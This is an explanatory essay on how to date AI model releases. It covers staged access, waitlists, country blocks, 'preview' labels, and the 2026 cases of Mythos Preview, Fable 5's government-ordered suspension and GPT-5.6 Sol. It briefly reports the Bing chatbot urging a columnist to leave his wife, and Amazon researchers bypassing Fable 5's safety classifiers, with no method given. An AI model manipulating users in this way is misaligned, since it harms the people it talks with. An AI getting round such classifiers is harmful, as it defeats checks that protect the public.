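It would be odd to call an evaluator's first login a release. Evaluators can't build a business on the model and often can't tell anyone about it, and their access may end when the testing does. It would also be odd to say that the first login ends the company's private use of the model, though a strict reading of Stix and colleagues' definition of internal deployment would imply this. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting testers the same month. If the first tester's login ended the private period, that period might have lasted only a few weeks after training, even though the public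 knew nothing about the model until the following year.

### GPT-4 reached the public through Bing first

Partner access has a stronger case for counting as release, because a partner can offer a model to millions of people. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft introduced a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot. Microsoft said the chatbot ran on a new OpenAI model that was more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT and customised for search, but it didn't name the model.

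Anyone could try a few sample questions, but full use required joining a waitlist. More than a million people signed up within two days, and Microsoft admitted them gradually. Some had very strange conversations. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a long one in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five questions and answers each. People were debating the behaviour of OpenAI's newest model in the press almost a month before OpenAI announced it.

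OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Microsoft confirmed the same day that Bing had been running an early version of it all along, so people had been using GPT-4 for up to 35 days without knowing which model it was.

OpenAI gave different groups access to GPT-4 on different terms. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use it on launch day, with a limit on the number of messages. Developers who wanted to build it into their own software had to join a waitlist for the API. Some companies, including the language-learning company Duolingo and Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, had been working with the model before the launch and could show products that day. Be My Eyes could also use GPT-4's ability to interpret images, which OpenAI withheld from everyone else at first.

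On 6 July 2023 OpenAI opened the GPT-4 API to all developers who had a record of paying their bills. The dates for GPT-4 are therefore:

| Date in 2023 | What happened | Days from the OpenAI launch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Microsoft starts admitting people to the new Bing, which runs an unnamed GPT-4 | −35 |
| 14 March | OpenAI names GPT-4 and opens it to ChatGPT Plus subscribers; API waitlist begins | 0 |
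| 6 July | All developers with a payment record can use the API | +114 |

Open access in the strict sense began on 14 March, through ChatGPT Plus. But there is a good case that the public first encountered the model's abilities on 7 February, because Microsoft gradually let in a great many people without vetting them as an evaluator or business partner would be vetted. A software developer still on the waitlist in June could fairly have said that GPT-4 was not yet available for building products. The first and last dates are 149 days apart.

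The missing name made a difference. Bing's users could judge how well the chatbot wrote, but they couldn't connect it to GPT-4's test results because OpenAI had not published any. Microsoft had also adapted the model for search and connected it to the web, so users couldn't tell which strengths and faults came from OpenAI's model. Users' experience in February is good evidence that a model of roughly GPT-4's ability was in public use, but much weaker evidence about the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI later sold.

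Nobody outside the two companies could have dated this release correctly in February 2023. By 1 March, the public had been using OpenAI's next model for three weeks, but a careful observer would still have listed it as private, with a censored interval that was still growing. A model that seems private today may likewise be in public use through a partner, under another name, and outsiders will find out only if one of the companies tells them.

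Developers themselves sometimes test unreleased models on outside users. In the week of 26 January 2026, up to ten days before Opus 4.6 launched, Anthropic compared it with Opus 4.5 in conversations that users outside the company had agreed to share. The users may not have known which model was answering them, in which case they were in a similar position to Bing's users, though for days instead of weeks. A trial like this is too limited to count as a release, but it shows that outsiders were using the model by then.

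### Gemini 4 Carbon led a public ranking before the public could use it

In February 2023 people were using GPT-4 without being told its name. In October 2026 people knew the name of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, along with a price and a test score, but most of them couldn't use it.

Google announced Carbon on 28 October in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), a post that presented it as the company's strongest model. That day, Carbon took first place on an index of nine tests run by Artificial Analysis, a company that measures and compares models. It scored 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) notes that Google was rolling the model out to selected users and that it was "not yet publicly available".

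The selected users were cybersecurity defenders in Google's Fairwind Program (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Google had started the programme on 2 September to give governments and trusted partners its most advanced tools for defending against hackers (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). It wanted to gather feedback and improve Carbon's safeguards before releasing the model broadly, which it promised to do "as soon as possible". Defenders were a sensible first choice because Carbon was good at finding security flaws, and early access let them start fixing those flaws before attackers had the same help.

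Google's own staff had Carbon even earlier. In its announcement, Google said that teams inside the company had seen the model work for days at a time. Varun Mohan, who leads Google's coding product Antigravity, wrote that people had enjoyed using it internally on their hardest tasks. Neither gave a date, but since staff had already seen it work for days at a time by 28 October, internal use must have begun at least several days before.

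On 10 November, 13 days after announcing Carbon, Google made it available to "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed a subscription to AI Ultra, which starts at $100 a month in the United States. Google gave no date for cheaper plans (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Still, no one needed Google's approval to subscribe, so open access began on 10 November.

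Google had done much the same with its previous model, Gemini 4 Argon. It gave approved Fairwind partners access on 30 September and opened the model more widely on 13 October, again after 13 days. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) ranked Argon level with GPT-6 Astra on 30 September, but noted that the public couldn't use it. Anyone who dates releases by when models enter this index will therefore date both Argon and Carbon 13 days too early.

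But subscribers could already use the next model, Gemini 4 Neon, in Antigravity when it entered the index on 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Adding 13 days to every Google date would therefore be wrong, and each model's date needs to be checked separately.

One can reasonably argue that Carbon was released on 28 October. Users were doing real work with it, which wasn't true of Sora's demonstration clips. The public could also compare Google's figures, which put Carbon first in 15 of 17 comparisons, with an independent test by Artificial Analysis. That test confirmed that Carbon was strong overall but found that it didn't lead in coding or office work. Franzen also reports that it made up answers more often than Argon on a test of factual knowledge.

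But on 28 October a business could not yet buy Carbon, even though its price was already public, at $2 per million input tokens (the small chunks of text by which companies bill). The price appeared 13 days before the model went on sale, although a published price is usually a good sign that a model is available to buy. A business outside Fairwind that wanted Google's best available model had to keep using Argon, which scored nine points lower on the index.

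The difference of 13 days is small compared with the 117 days for o3 or the 298 for Sora, but in late 2026 it was long enough to affect who got to use the leading model. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Neon had all passed Carbon on the index by 18 November, so the public could have used Carbon for at most eight days while it was in first place. The defenders in the Fairwind Program had already had it for 13 days when the public got access.

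## How far do waitlists, paid tiers, countries and "preview" labels move the date?

When Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to the public on 10 November 2026, AI Ultra subscribers could use it that day, but people on cheaper plans had to wait. Many models are rolled out in stages like this. Developers also admit people from waitlists, hold back features they have already demonstrated, or keep calling a model a "preview" for months after anyone can use it. A model opened in any of these ways has several defensible release dates, which can be a few days to more than a year apart.

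### Waitlists and invitations

A waitlist lets a company admit users at a pace its computers and safety staff can handle, and stop if something goes wrong.

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022 and limited access with a waitlist. It began with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. It then admitted 1,000 people a week, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). On 20 July it began selling extra images and promised to invite a million people from the waitlist "over the coming weeks" (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). It dropped the waitlist on 28 September (Silicon Republic, *DALL-E is now available to everyone without a waitlist*, 2022). On 3 November it opened the API in public beta, which let developers use the model in their own software.

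DALL·E 2 has no single admission date because, as with any waitlist, people got in on different days. Someone who signed up on 10 April would have waited 106 days if invited on 25 July, or 148 days if invited on 5 September. A single figure for the whole list would have to be an average or median of everyone's wait, which outsiders can't calculate.

Going by OpenAI's totals, nearly all of the more than 1.5 million people using DALL·E 2 by 28 September must have got access in the ten weeks after 20 July. Admitting 1,000 people a week from 6 April to 20 July would have added only 15,000 users, and even a rate several times higher would have accounted for only a small share of the total.

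Strictly, open access began on 28 September, 175 days after the announcement, because until then OpenAI decided who got in. But by then it had let in more than a million people, presumably without looking closely at most of them. For a study of when the ability to make such pictures spread, a better date is 20 July, when OpenAI announced the paid beta. OpenAI's own timeline, published that September, puts the start of the beta in June, but the July announcement is the safer record because it was posted on the day.

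Invitations work a little differently, because friends can bring each other in. OpenAI released Sora 2, the successor to its first video generator, on 30 September 2025 in a new iPhone app for the United States and Canada. Anyone there could download the app but needed an invitation to use it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) explains that the company wanted people to join with their friends. This doesn't quite fit the definition of gated access, since OpenAI was not vetting each person. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Sora App Adds Character Cameos and Video Stitching Tools* (2025) reports that the app still passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

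On 30 October, 30 days after the launch, OpenAI let people in the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea sign up without an invitation "for a limited time". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Brings Sora Video-Generating App to Android Devices* (2025) reported that new users needed a code again when the Android version came out on 4 November. Someone in Toronto could therefore join without an invitation on an iPhone in October, but not on an Android phone five days later.

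Sora 2 was also available outside the app. Developers got a preview through the API on 6 October, according to Gizmodo's *Can You Access Sora 2 Outside the US and Canada in 2026?* (2026), and presumably did not need invitation codes. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Pro subscribers a higher-quality version on the web from launch day, but didn't make clear whether they needed an invitation. If they didn't, open access began that day for anyone willing to pay $200 a month. Otherwise, it probably began on 6 October. People who only wanted the free app had to wait until 30 October.

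The start date is uncertain too. OpenAI gave the app to all its staff in the week before launch, but the Sora team had been playing with its main feature, which puts a real person into a generated video, for several months. The lag is about a week if measured from company-wide use, but months if measured from the team's first use.

### Paid tiers

OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, but it was short of graphics processors, so the only ChatGPT users who got the model that day were Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. Altman said the company would add tens of thousands of processors the following week. Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, started getting GPT-4.5 on 5 March, six days after the launch. OpenAI never put it on the free plan.

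But the Pro plan wasn't the cheapest way to try GPT-4.5. Developers could use it through the API from the first day, at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. A question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of the same length cost:

0.001 × $75 + 0.001 × $150 = $0.225

Anyone who set up a developer account could ask GPT-4.5 a question on 27 February for less than 25 cents. People who date a release from the subscription page alone can easily miss this.

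Google first showed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 20 May 2025 and opened it 73 days later, on 1 August. It was available only to subscribers to AI Ultra, which then cost $249.99 a month in the United States, and Google limited how many questions they could ask each day. This still counts as open access under the definition used here. A $250 monthly fee excludes most households, but a newspaper, a rival laboratory or a criminal group can afford it. The first paid tier is therefore a good enough date for when outsiders could first test or misuse a model, but a poor one for when ordinary people started using it.

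A more recent case is GPT-5.5. *AI Model Release Tracker*, a list kept by the marketing analytics company Evertune, dates the start of the model's rollout to paying ChatGPT users to 23 April 2026, with API access to follow. On 5 May, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default for everyone, including free users. GPT-5.5 Instant was a separate model that replaced GPT-5.3 Instant, so the 12 days between the two dates don't measure how long free users waited for GPT-5.5.

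A new model can also reach free users on its release date. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026, it made the model the default on both its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, according to the same tracker.

### Countries

A company can also open a model in some countries and block it in others, usually by checking the location of a user's connection or app-store account. The first Sora reached the EU and the UK 81 days after the United States. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings Sora video generator to UK and EU*, Altman attributed the delay partly to EU rules on AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator for ChatGPT subscribers* noted that at the December launch he had warned that future models might come to the EU late or not at all, but did not say which rule caused the problem.

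EU law can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also left out the UK and Switzerland. Both have their own data protection laws, and OpenAI may have found it simpler to handle the whole region together. Without a more specific statement from the company, it is impossible to tell how much of the 81-day delay was due to legal work and how much to the shortage of computing power that OpenAI also faced that December.

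Other European delays have been longer. Techzine's *Sora is now available in the EU, was patience a virtue?* compares Sora's wait with four months for Google's chatbot Bard in 2023. It also mentions Meta AI, the assistant in WhatsApp and Facebook, which was still unavailable in the EU at the time. Meta began offering a text-only version there on 20 March 2025, about 540 days after the American launch. But Meta AI is a product, and Europeans could download many of the Llama models behind it in the meantime, so they waited much less time for a model of similar ability than for the assistant.

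Sora 2 never reached Europe. According to Gizmodo, the app was available in only seven countries before OpenAI closed it on 26 April 2026, and the UK, Australia and India were not among them. For a European counting from 30 September 2025, the wait is a censored interval of 208 days, because the app closed before it was released there. Country dates also need checking, since Gizmodo dates the app's arrival in five Asian countries to November 2025, but MacRumors had already reported all five on 30 October.

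The shared name also confused users. In *International Sora access help*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber in South Africa complained that Sora was blocked although the country was on OpenAI's list. The list was for the first Sora, which was still running on the web, but the subscriber had landed on the Sora 2 page. A button marked "Go back to the old Sora" solved the problem. A record of when "Sora" reached South Africa therefore has to specify which version.

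People can also get around some country blocks with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else, according to a Gizmodo article that also recommends one. A VPN doesn't help if the service requires a local phone number, payment card or app-store account. Some Europeans probably used Sora 2 through a VPN, but nobody has counted them, so the official country list is the only practical basis for a date.

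### Features that arrive after the model

A company can open a model to everyone but hold back some of its abilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. At the launch on 13 May 2024, the demonstration that people remembered was a live spoken conversation in which the model responded in about a third of a second, laughed and changed its tone. Text and image understanding started reaching users that day. OpenAI promised the new voice mode to some Plus subscribers within weeks, then in June postponed it by a month. It said it needed to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content, and to prepare its systems for millions of users.

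| Date | What users could get from GPT-4o | Days from launch |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Text answers, including answers about images | 0 |
| 30 July 2024 | The new voice mode, for a small group of Plus subscribers | 78 |
| 24 September 2024 | The new voice mode, for Plus and Team subscribers outside Europe | 134 |
| 22 October 2024 | The new voice mode, for Plus subscribers in the EU | 162 |
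| 12 December 2024 | Live video during a spoken conversation | 213 |
| 25 March 2025 | Pictures made by GPT-4o itself | 316 |

OpenAI had shown all of these abilities in some form on the first day. Several of the later dates mark only the start of a rollout, and many people waited longer.

ChatGPT's older voice mode stayed in the app throughout. It used one model to turn speech into text, a second to write an answer and a third to read it aloud. Somebody who chose GPT-4o in June 2024 and pressed the voice button heard GPT-4o's answers through this older system, without the quick replies or the laughter. They could easily have thought that they had the new feature and that the demonstration had been exaggerated.

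The right date depends on whether it is for the model or for a particular ability. GPT-4o became available on 13 May 2024, but the ability to hold a natural spoken conversation became available to a few people on 30 July and more widely on 24 September. If a study of voice fraud used the model's launch date, the study period would begin more than four months too early, measured from the September release.

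A feature can also be restricted by both plan and country. According to Evertune's tracker, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT a better memory of past conversations on 5 June 2026, but only for Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. The tracker gives only that date, although a free user in Germany was still waiting for the feature to reach both free accounts and Germany.

### Experimental, preview and stable

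Developers also attach labels to models, which describe how far customers can rely on them. Google publishes definitions for its API:

| Label | Suitable for a finished product? | What Google may change |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Usually not | It may withdraw or alter access |
| Preview | Possibly, though often with tighter limits on use | It may retire the model with at least two weeks' notice |
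| Stable | Yes, for most products | The model usually stays the same |

Google also uses the label "latest", which always points to the newest version of a model, whether experimental, preview or stable, so it doesn't indicate a release stage. Software that uses this label can switch to a different model without the developer changing anything. Google gives two weeks' notice of a switch by email.

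None of these labels restricts who can use a model. In March 2025, Google's *Experimental models* described even experimental models as "available for all users". Google warned that it could swap one for another without notice and did not promise that any would become stable. These warnings about reliability matter a great deal to a company building a product, but hardly at all to someone who wants to know what the model can do.

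Gemini 2.5 Pro went through experimental, preview and stable stages. Google released the experimental model to developers and Gemini Advanced subscribers on 25 March 2025, and opened it to free users within days. A paid preview followed in April, with new versions on 6 May and 5 June, and the stable model came out on 17 June. Google Cloud's *Model versions* gives 17 June as the release date, 84 days after the public started using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

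The model improved during part of that time, and only its label changed during the rest. Epoch AI dates the June version's publication to 5 June and its release to 17 June. Google did not change the model between those dates, so people already had the finished product for 12 days under the name "preview". The March version was a different checkpoint, so pairing a June test score with the date 25 March puts the score too early, which is the same mistake as with o3 but in the opposite direction.

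Other models are never labelled "stable". Gemini 3 Pro came out as a preview on 18 November 2025, and Google had shut that preview down by July 2026. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was still a preview that month, more than four months after its release. OpenAI sold GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" and removed it from the API on 14 July 2025. Under a rule that requires general availability, all three would count as unreleased while people were using them. By contrast, Google called Gemini 3.8 Live generally available on the day it came out, 15 September 2026.

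### DeepSeek V4

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so a "preview" label has even less effect on access. On 24 April 2026 it put a preview of V4 on its chat site and API and published the model files in two sizes, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. According to DeepSeek (2026), the company was already using V4 for coding before that date.

The date of general availability is harder to establish. On 29 June DeepSeek announced that the official version would come in mid-July, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026). Evertune's tracker lists V4 as generally available on 20 July, but DeepSeek's change log, *更新日志*, has no entry for that day. It dates the release of the official V4-Flash to 31 July, in the API only, and that of the official V4-Pro to 13 August, in the app, on the web and in the API. DeepSeek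 headed its English announcement that day "DeepSeek-V4-Pro GA Release" (GA stands for general availability).

The 20 July date probably began as a prediction. On 19 July the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *DeepSeek V4「满血版」曝光了！最快明天发布*, predicted that the official version would be released "as early as tomorrow". Some users were already getting it in a limited test without being told. According to the article, a user probably had the new version if the model's written reasoning opened with "I'm" or "I'll" instead of "Let me". Users in the test may well have had the official V4 by 20 July, but this was a staged test on some accounts, not the general release.

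V4-Flash became generally available 98 days after the preview and V4-Pro 111 days after it, according to DeepSeek's own dates. The V4-Flash figure is debatable because the change log describes the "official" version as being in public beta.

Time zones can also shift a date by a day. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, wrote on 12 August that the official Pro was available through OpenRouter, but could not find an announcement from DeepSeek. Evertune also gives 12 August. Beijing is 15 hours ahead of California in summer, which may fully explain the one-day difference from the "0813" in the model's name. DeepSeek's price change also has two dates for the same moment, 16 August at 16:00 UTC in the English post and midnight at the start of 17 August, Beijing time, in the Chinese log.

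The official V4-Flash was a new version, unlike the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro, which matched its last preview. It had the same structure and size as the April preview, but DeepSeek had redone the last phase of training. DeepSeek reported that it scored far above even the April preview of the larger V4-Pro on tests of agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Someone who downloaded V4-Flash in April and never updated it has a noticeably weaker model than someone who downloaded it in August.

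V4 is therefore best recorded as several releases. The previews had open access from 24 April, the official Flash from 31 July and the official Pro from 13 August. A database that allows only one date for V4 should use 24 April, because anyone could use and download the model from that day, and should leave out the August scores.

### Which restriction causes the longest wait?

The table shows the number of days between a model's first demonstration or limited access and its wider access. For countries that got access later, the count starts when users elsewhere got it. The table includes GPT-4's API waitlist and o3's later opening to Enterprise customers.

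| Restriction | Waits in days |
|---|---|
| Features | GPT-4o's voice 134, live video 213, pictures 316 |
| Countries | GPT-4o's voice in the EU 28, first Sora 81, Bard about 120, Meta AI about 540, Sora 2 in Europe never |
| Waitlists and invitations | Sora 2's app 30, GPT-4's API 114, DALL·E 2 175 |
| Labels | Gemini 3.8 Live 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash 61, Gemini 2.5 Pro 84, V4-Flash 98, V4-Pro 111, Gemini 3 Pro never |
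| Paid tiers | GPT-4.5 6, o3 7 |

The rows run from the longest median wait to the shortest, counting "never" as the longest. Features come first at 213 days and paid tiers last at about a week. Countries, waitlists and labels fall between roughly 90 and 120 days, too close together to rank with so few cases. The paid-tier figure understates the wait because it leaves out models that never reached the cheaper plans, such as GPT-4.5 on ChatGPT's free plan.

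These waits are probably longer than average, since people write about a delay when it is long enough to annoy them and rarely report that a model reached Germany on the same day as the United States.

Of the five restrictions, only waitlists and invitations postpone the date of open access, because they can keep all members of the public out until the developer admits them. Under the others, somebody can already use the model, even if it costs $200 a month, works in only two countries, can't yet speak or is labelled a "preview", so a long wait for everyone else doesn't change the date.

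## How should a release be dated when access stays restricted or is withdrawn?

Access to a model usually widens over time, as waitlists shrink and the app reaches more countries, until almost anyone who wants the model can use it. Two cases in 2026 broke this pattern. Anthropic announced a model that it had decided not to offer to the public, then opened access to a related model with safeguards, but had to shut that model off three days later. Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI launched its best model for about 20 customers that the US government had approved.

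### Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. According to the system card, Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time it reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use an early version widely. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. Because the review took 24 hours, a working version existed at least a day earlier.

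On 7 April, 42 days later, Anthropic announced the model and offered it through a programme called Project Glasswing to selected organisations that maintain important software. These partners could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic also published a system card of more than 240 pages, its first for a model it wasn't putting on general sale.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking ability. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, an ability as useful to criminals as to companies trying to fix their software. Anthropic's own safety policy did not require the restriction. The company thought the risk from new biological or chemical weapons would have stayed low after a general release, though it was far from certain of this.

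In the same system card, Anthropic describes its decision "not to release" the model for general availability and its decision "to release the model to a small number of partners". The card could therefore be cited as evidence for a release on 7 April or for no release at all. Under the definitions used here, 7 April is both the announcement date and the day partners' gated access began, and Mythos Preview has no open access date.

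The table lists the main events up to the summer.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Internal use of an early Mythos Preview begins | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Staff and selected partners |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5: the public; Mythos 5: approved partners |
| 12 June | The US government issues a directive and Anthropic disables both models | No customers |
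| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | Those organisations, by 30 June |
| 30 June | The government lifts its export controls | No change for the public yet |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Fable 5: the public; Mythos 5: approved partners |

Gated access can grow a lot without becoming open. Robelk's *Fable 5 is nothing besides expensive loops* reproduces an Anthropic notice of 2 June about extending Project Glasswing to roughly 150 more organisations, all chosen by Anthropic, in over fifteen countries.

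### Does Fable 5 count as the release of Mythos?

Fable 5, for the public, and Mythos 5, for approved partners, are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

The most relevant safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous requests. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice. The same happens if someone seems to be collecting answers to train a rival model. Anthropic reported at launch that these switches affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

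Journalists described the launch differently. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) presented Fable 5 as a public version of the model that Anthropic had considered too disruptive for more than a handful of organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) emphasised that the public version would be blocked from cybersecurity tasks. A reader could reasonably conclude from Axios that Mythos came out on 9 June, but from Bloomberg that the cybersecurity capabilities that had made it famous were not released that day.

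Strictly, Fable 5 can't be the release of Mythos Preview, because it is a newer model. Anthropic expected partners who moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 to find Mythos 5 comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases. By 5 December, 284 days after its internal use began, Mythos Preview had no open access date.

A study of abilities rather than named models needs scores from the public version, as with o3. For programming, these exist. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists results on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, for all the models concerned:

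| Model | Who could use it | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public | 69.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Approved partners | 77.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | The public | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Approved partners | 80.3% |

On this evidence, from 9 June the public could use a model that programmed at least as well as Mythos Preview. That was 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced and 105 days after its internal use began.

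The launch of Fable 5 released Mythos-level programming but not Mythos-level hacking or biology. In Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8 instead, and OpenAI left Fable 5 out of a genetics test because it refused most of the questions.

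The 5% figure is an average, so the rate can differ widely between users. Suppose one user in 25 works in a blocked field and triggers the classifiers in every session, while nobody else ever does. If everyone has the same number of sessions, the overall rate is only 4%, but that one user pays for Fable 5 and gets many answers from Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that it might block some harmless requests at first.

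*Behold Mythos!* notes that Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked requests. This combination still came first on its index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8 alone. That score is the right one to pair with 9 June because it measures what the public could use.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive under export-control rules. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included its own foreign employees, so the order also affected internal use. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed online.

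Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If they start doing so, a similar order could cut off foreigners while Americans keep their access. The model's withdrawal date would then depend on the user's nationality, even among people in the same office.

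The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the results were minor and that other public models could produce them. It objected to recalling a commercial product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a narrow finding. Two days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the release of the most powerful models should be "blocked or reversed" if they didn't meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The two positions are compatible because Anthropic accepted that governments should have this power but wanted a fair and transparent legal process for using it.

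The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained closed to the general public, as Schenck (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*. Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones.

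The product had changed slightly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that in more than 99% of cases blocks the technique Amazon reported, but also flags more harmless programming requests. So a programmer might have found Fable 5 somewhat less useful in July than in June. Anthropic does not mention any change to the underlying model.

For most purposes, it is better to date the release of Fable 5 to 9 June, when anyone could first use it, than to 1 July, when lasting access began. In the three days before the shutdown, people did real work with the model, and rivals and critics could test it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities*, a commentary written during the shutdown, also counts from the June launch and remarks that three days were enough for many people "to learn to love Fable".

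Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo its release. GPT-4.5 still counts as released even though OpenAI removed it from its API in July 2025. Fable 5 would also have counted if it had stayed offline for good, although it would have been available to the public only for a very short time.

However, a single date can't show that the model was unavailable for 19 days. By 9 July, a month after launch, the public had been able to use it on only 11 of 30 days. A company deciding whether to build a product on Fable 5 would care more about its availability than its launch date. A good record therefore needs the first day of open access, the dates of any interruption and, eventually, the day the developer retires the model.

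A rule that depends on public access would also need to cover interruptions. Patel's proposed 90-day wait, counted from 9 June, would end on 7 September if it ran continuously and on 26 September if it paused while the public had no access. Without a pause, a company could open a model to the public for a day, withdraw it and let the wait run out.

Fable 5 can be withdrawn in this way only because it runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. When DeepSeek published the files for V4, people could save their own copies. An order could have stopped further downloads from official sites, but it couldn't have removed the copies already on people's machines. Once a downloadable model is openly available, that access is much harder to reverse.

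Companies also withdraw models from particular plans for commercial reasons. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only until 22 June and charge separately after that, because it didn't know whether it would have enough computing power. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, reports that Anthropic included the model in its Max and Team Premium plans from 20 July. Willison thought competition from GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable. The terms changed several times in six weeks, but the open access date stays the same because people could always pay per use.

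### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations. Sol was the strongest, and Terra and Luna were cheaper. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities in advance, and that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

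The government's part in choosing the partners is not entirely clear. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reports that officials approved each of the roughly 20 partners individually. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) also describes the customers as approved, and adds that OpenAI had not named any of them. Access was gated either way, but the government's role matters in determining whether it or the company caused the delay.

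OpenAI wrote in the announcement that government control over access should not become "the long-term default". It argued that the arrangement kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It had agreed to the arrangement because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release while it worked with the government on a repeatable process. President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary vetting earlier that month, but officials had not settled the details.

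Open access began on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement. ChatGPT subscribers on the Plus plan and above could use Sol, as could developers through the API. Free users got Terra in some of OpenAI's products. OpenAI opened the models gradually over 24 hours, so some people may have had to wait until 10 July. OpenAI described the launch as general availability, so the label coincided with open access.

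The short preview still left conflicting records. Constantin's headline puts OpenAI's release of Sol on 26 June, while a model catalogue from the software company Box lists the release date as 9 July. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) originally covered the limited preview. On 11 July the site changed the headline and text to report general availability, but a photo caption still described GPT-5.6 as "launching only as a limited preview". Someone collecting dates automatically could find both stages described as the launch on that page.

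The word "preview" is not a reliable guide to access either. DeepSeek had used it two months earlier for a version of V4 that anyone could download, and OpenAI now used it for Sol, which had about 20 customers. On 1 July Sol and Mythos Preview looked the same to an ordinary user, but their developers had announced different plans. OpenAI had promised on the first day to open Sol "in the coming weeks", so its release was delayed, whereas Anthropic had decided against general availability for Mythos Preview and had no release planned.

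OpenAI's staff had Sol before any of these customers. The company reported that its researchers' average daily use during internal testing of GPT-5.6, measured by the amount of text produced, was more than twice the highest level for GPT-5.5. The 13 days therefore cover only the last part of the time between internal use and open access, and the company didn't say when internal use began.

### Models for approved users only

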